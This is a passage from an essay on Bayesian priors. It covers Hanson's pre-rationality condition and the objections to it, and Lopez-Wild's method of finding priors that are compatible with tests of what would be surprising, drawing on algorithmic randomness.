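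Hanson replied to Demski that his condition was a constraint on rational beliefs, and that it's too much to ask for a procedure that makes any agent rational. Demski compares this to John Nash defining an equilibrium before anyone could explain how players would reach one. He accepts that Hanson didn't have to supply the procedure at the outset, but thinks it will count against the condition if nobody can ever find one. Demski's position seems fair to both sides, though for now the machine is still at 0.9.

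Dai also objects that the argument would apply equally to values, since genes and upbringing shape those too. Few people think siblings should average their values. Hanson replies that calling an event unlikely differs from saying one cares less about its outcome. This distinction is reasonable for ordinary agents, but it doesn't answer the objection if a prior is itself a measure of caring, as Dai suggested for updateless agents, because two such agents could have different priors without disagreeing about any fact.

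### What fixes the pre-prior

Hanson's condition relates a prior to a pre-prior but puts no limit on the pre-prior, so any prior meets the condition with some pre-prior. One can construct such a pre-prior by choosing any probabilities for the possible assignments and then, under each assignment, giving the world the probabilities that the agent's prior would give it. The row of the first table where the coin and the bridge are related uses this construction. The condition therefore rules out a prior only when combined with further beliefs about the prior's origin, such as the belief that the coin was unrelated to the bridge.

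An agent's pre-prior, q₁, has causes too, so one can introduce a distribution q₂ over the ways the agent could have received different pre-priors. The same condition then requires q₂, given that the agent received q₁, to equal q₁. Justifying q₂ in the same way requires a q₃, and so on. However many levels one adds, the condition never fixes the distribution at the top, so this is the general regress of priors again. Agents with an origin dispute also have different pre-priors, so if they are pre-rational one level up, they must also disagree about where their pre-priors came from.

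Demski objects that real agents don't have pre-priors. If theorists attribute a pre-prior to an agent, it is unclear why the agent should care whether its prior agrees with that pre-prior. The pre-prior could instead describe the agent's own beliefs about what would have been true if it had started with a different prior. Demski finds this less objectionable, but it requires an account of such counterfactual beliefs, and he doubts that it is the right way to formalise the argument. He would prefer a condition stated within the agent's ordinary prior, so that an agent that learned how its prior was made would correct its beliefs in the right way.

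In the same discussion, Demski describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's opposing view that every chain of justification ends somewhere, so finding bias in the process that created a prior isn't by itself a reason to give it up. A commenter adds that justification may be circular. For example, we trust our senses partly because evolution favours accurate ones, and we know about evolution through our senses. Neither point justifies the prior of the machine at 0.9, which knows a good deal about the programmer's coin and has no evidence about the bridge. Hanson's argument is most persuasive in cases like this, where the agent has better grounds for its beliefs about the prior's origin than for the prior itself.

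### Finding the prior that fits one's judgements

Hanson's agents know what their priors are and ask whether to keep them. Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Testing for Priors*, considers agents who don't know which prior represents their beliefs, much like Demski's designers with candidates P1 and P2. For example, a statistician who wants to estimate a completely unknown distribution over the real numbers needs a prior over all such distributions. Specifying one generally takes infinitely many numbers, far more than anyone has opinions about, so statisticians tend to choose priors that are convenient to work with. Lopez-Wild is broadly sympathetic to subjective Bayesians but thinks they should give more guidance to people who don't know which prior represents their beliefs.

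He imagines a student who has to test irregular coins from an unfamiliar part of the world. She can't write down a prior for them, but she can name sequences that would surprise her, such as a long run of heads or strict alternation between heads and tails. His method has three steps:

1. The student writes a program that lists surprising beginnings of sequences, arranged in levels. Every sequence in one level is also in the level before, and the first level must leave some sequences out.
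2. She keeps every prior that gives level n a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. Lopez-Wild calls these priors compatible with her test.
3. She chooses one of the compatible priors or combines several.

The idea comes from algorithmic randomness, a theory of which individual infinite sequences are typical of a given probability distribution. Martin-Löf starts with the distribution and considers all the tests whose nth level has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A sequence is random if no such test contains it at every level. Lopez-Wild instead starts with a test and looks for the distributions that fit it.

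Suppose the student puts a sequence in level n if its first 10n flips are all the same. A fair coin gives level 1 a probability of 1/512, under the limit of 1/2, and it also stays under the limit at every later level. So does a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, which gives level 1 a probability of about 0.35. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time fails because it gives level 1 a probability of about 0.60.

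Under Laplace's prior, which spreads probability evenly over the coin's possible biases, the first m flips are all identical with probability 2/(m + 1). The prior passes the first four levels but fails the fifth, where the probability of 50 identical flips is 0.039 and the limit is 0.031. If the student had used runs of 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, the prior would have passed every level. Yet both tests single out the same two infinite sequences, all heads and all tails. Lopez-Wild says that the method doesn't require precise numerical beliefs, but deciding which level a sequence belongs in amounts to putting a number on how surprising it is.

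### What Lopez-Wild proves

Lopez-Wild's first theorem is that every test has a compatible prior that a computer can calculate. His proof constructs one that gives everything in level 1 a probability of zero and divides the probability equally wherever a sequence can still continue in two ways. For the student's test, this prior makes tails certain on the tenth flip if the first nine are heads. She had said only that ten heads would surprise her, but if they came up, she would have to condition on an event with probability zero. The theorem doesn't require her to choose this prior, and the fair-coin prior would serve her better.

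But the theorem can't hold for every test. Some known programs eventually flag a beginning of every sequence a computer could print, but leave some other sequences unflagged. Suppose every level of a test consists of the sequences flagged by such a program. A compatible prior must give these sequences a total probability below every 2⁻ⁿ, and therefore zero. Yet given any computable prior, a computer can print a sequence one flip at a time, always choosing a flip that keeps the probability of what it has printed above zero. The program eventually flags a beginning of this sequence, and that beginning would need both positive and zero probability. So no computable prior is compatible with this test. The proof doesn't account for beginnings that are not yet flagged but whose continuations all eventually will be. It works for tests like the student's, where one can check for such dead ends.

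His second theorem shows that a program following the test can eventually rule out any incompatible prior, as the fifth level ruled out Laplace's. The program may never be able to confirm that a prior is compatible, because a later level could still exclude it.

The student may still have many priors left, and their predictions needn't converge. A prior for a fair coin and a prior for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time both pass her test, but their predictions always differ. Lopez-Wild suggests giving each candidate in a computable list a positive weight and using the weighted average as the prior. For each candidate, the average gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the candidate gives it. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, each candidate therefore assigns probability 1 to the average's predictions converging to its own. Lopez-Wild also proves that a sequence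 is random for the average exactly when it is random for at least one of the candidates.

The method takes the student's judgements of surprise as given, and she also has to supply the weights. Lopez-Wild acknowledges that the dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians returns here. He suggests that she could choose the weights by her own opinion, by maximum entropy, or by another test that applies to priors instead of sequences. That test would probably leave her with several sets of weights, so she would need a further reason to prefer one.

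### Cause and judgement can conflict

Suppose a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a machine expects an unfamiliar coin to land heads 90% or 10% of the time, and the machine gets 90%. When asked what would surprise it, the machine lists sequences that are mostly tails. Its prior can easily pass Lopez-Wild's test because the same flip produced both the prior and its judgements about what would be surprising. By Hanson's standard, the machine should give up the prior because the programmer's flip had nothing to do with the unfamiliar coin.

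The opposite can happen to siblings who follow Hanson's advice and average out their inherited optimism. Neither sibling's prior then depends on which genes she happened to get. But the pessimist's new prior may give a high probability to outcomes that still astonish her, in which case it wouldn't represent her beliefs by Lopez-Wild's standard.

An embedded agent would have trouble relying on Hanson's standard alone, because it must use the prior it is trying to check to interpret evidence about how it was made. The origin of its basic assumptions about evidence is also harder to investigate than a programmer's coin. Lopez-Wild's method doesn't require the agent to know its origin. It can help the agent find a prior that matches its judgements, but if a faulty process produced those judgements, the prior will reproduce the fault.
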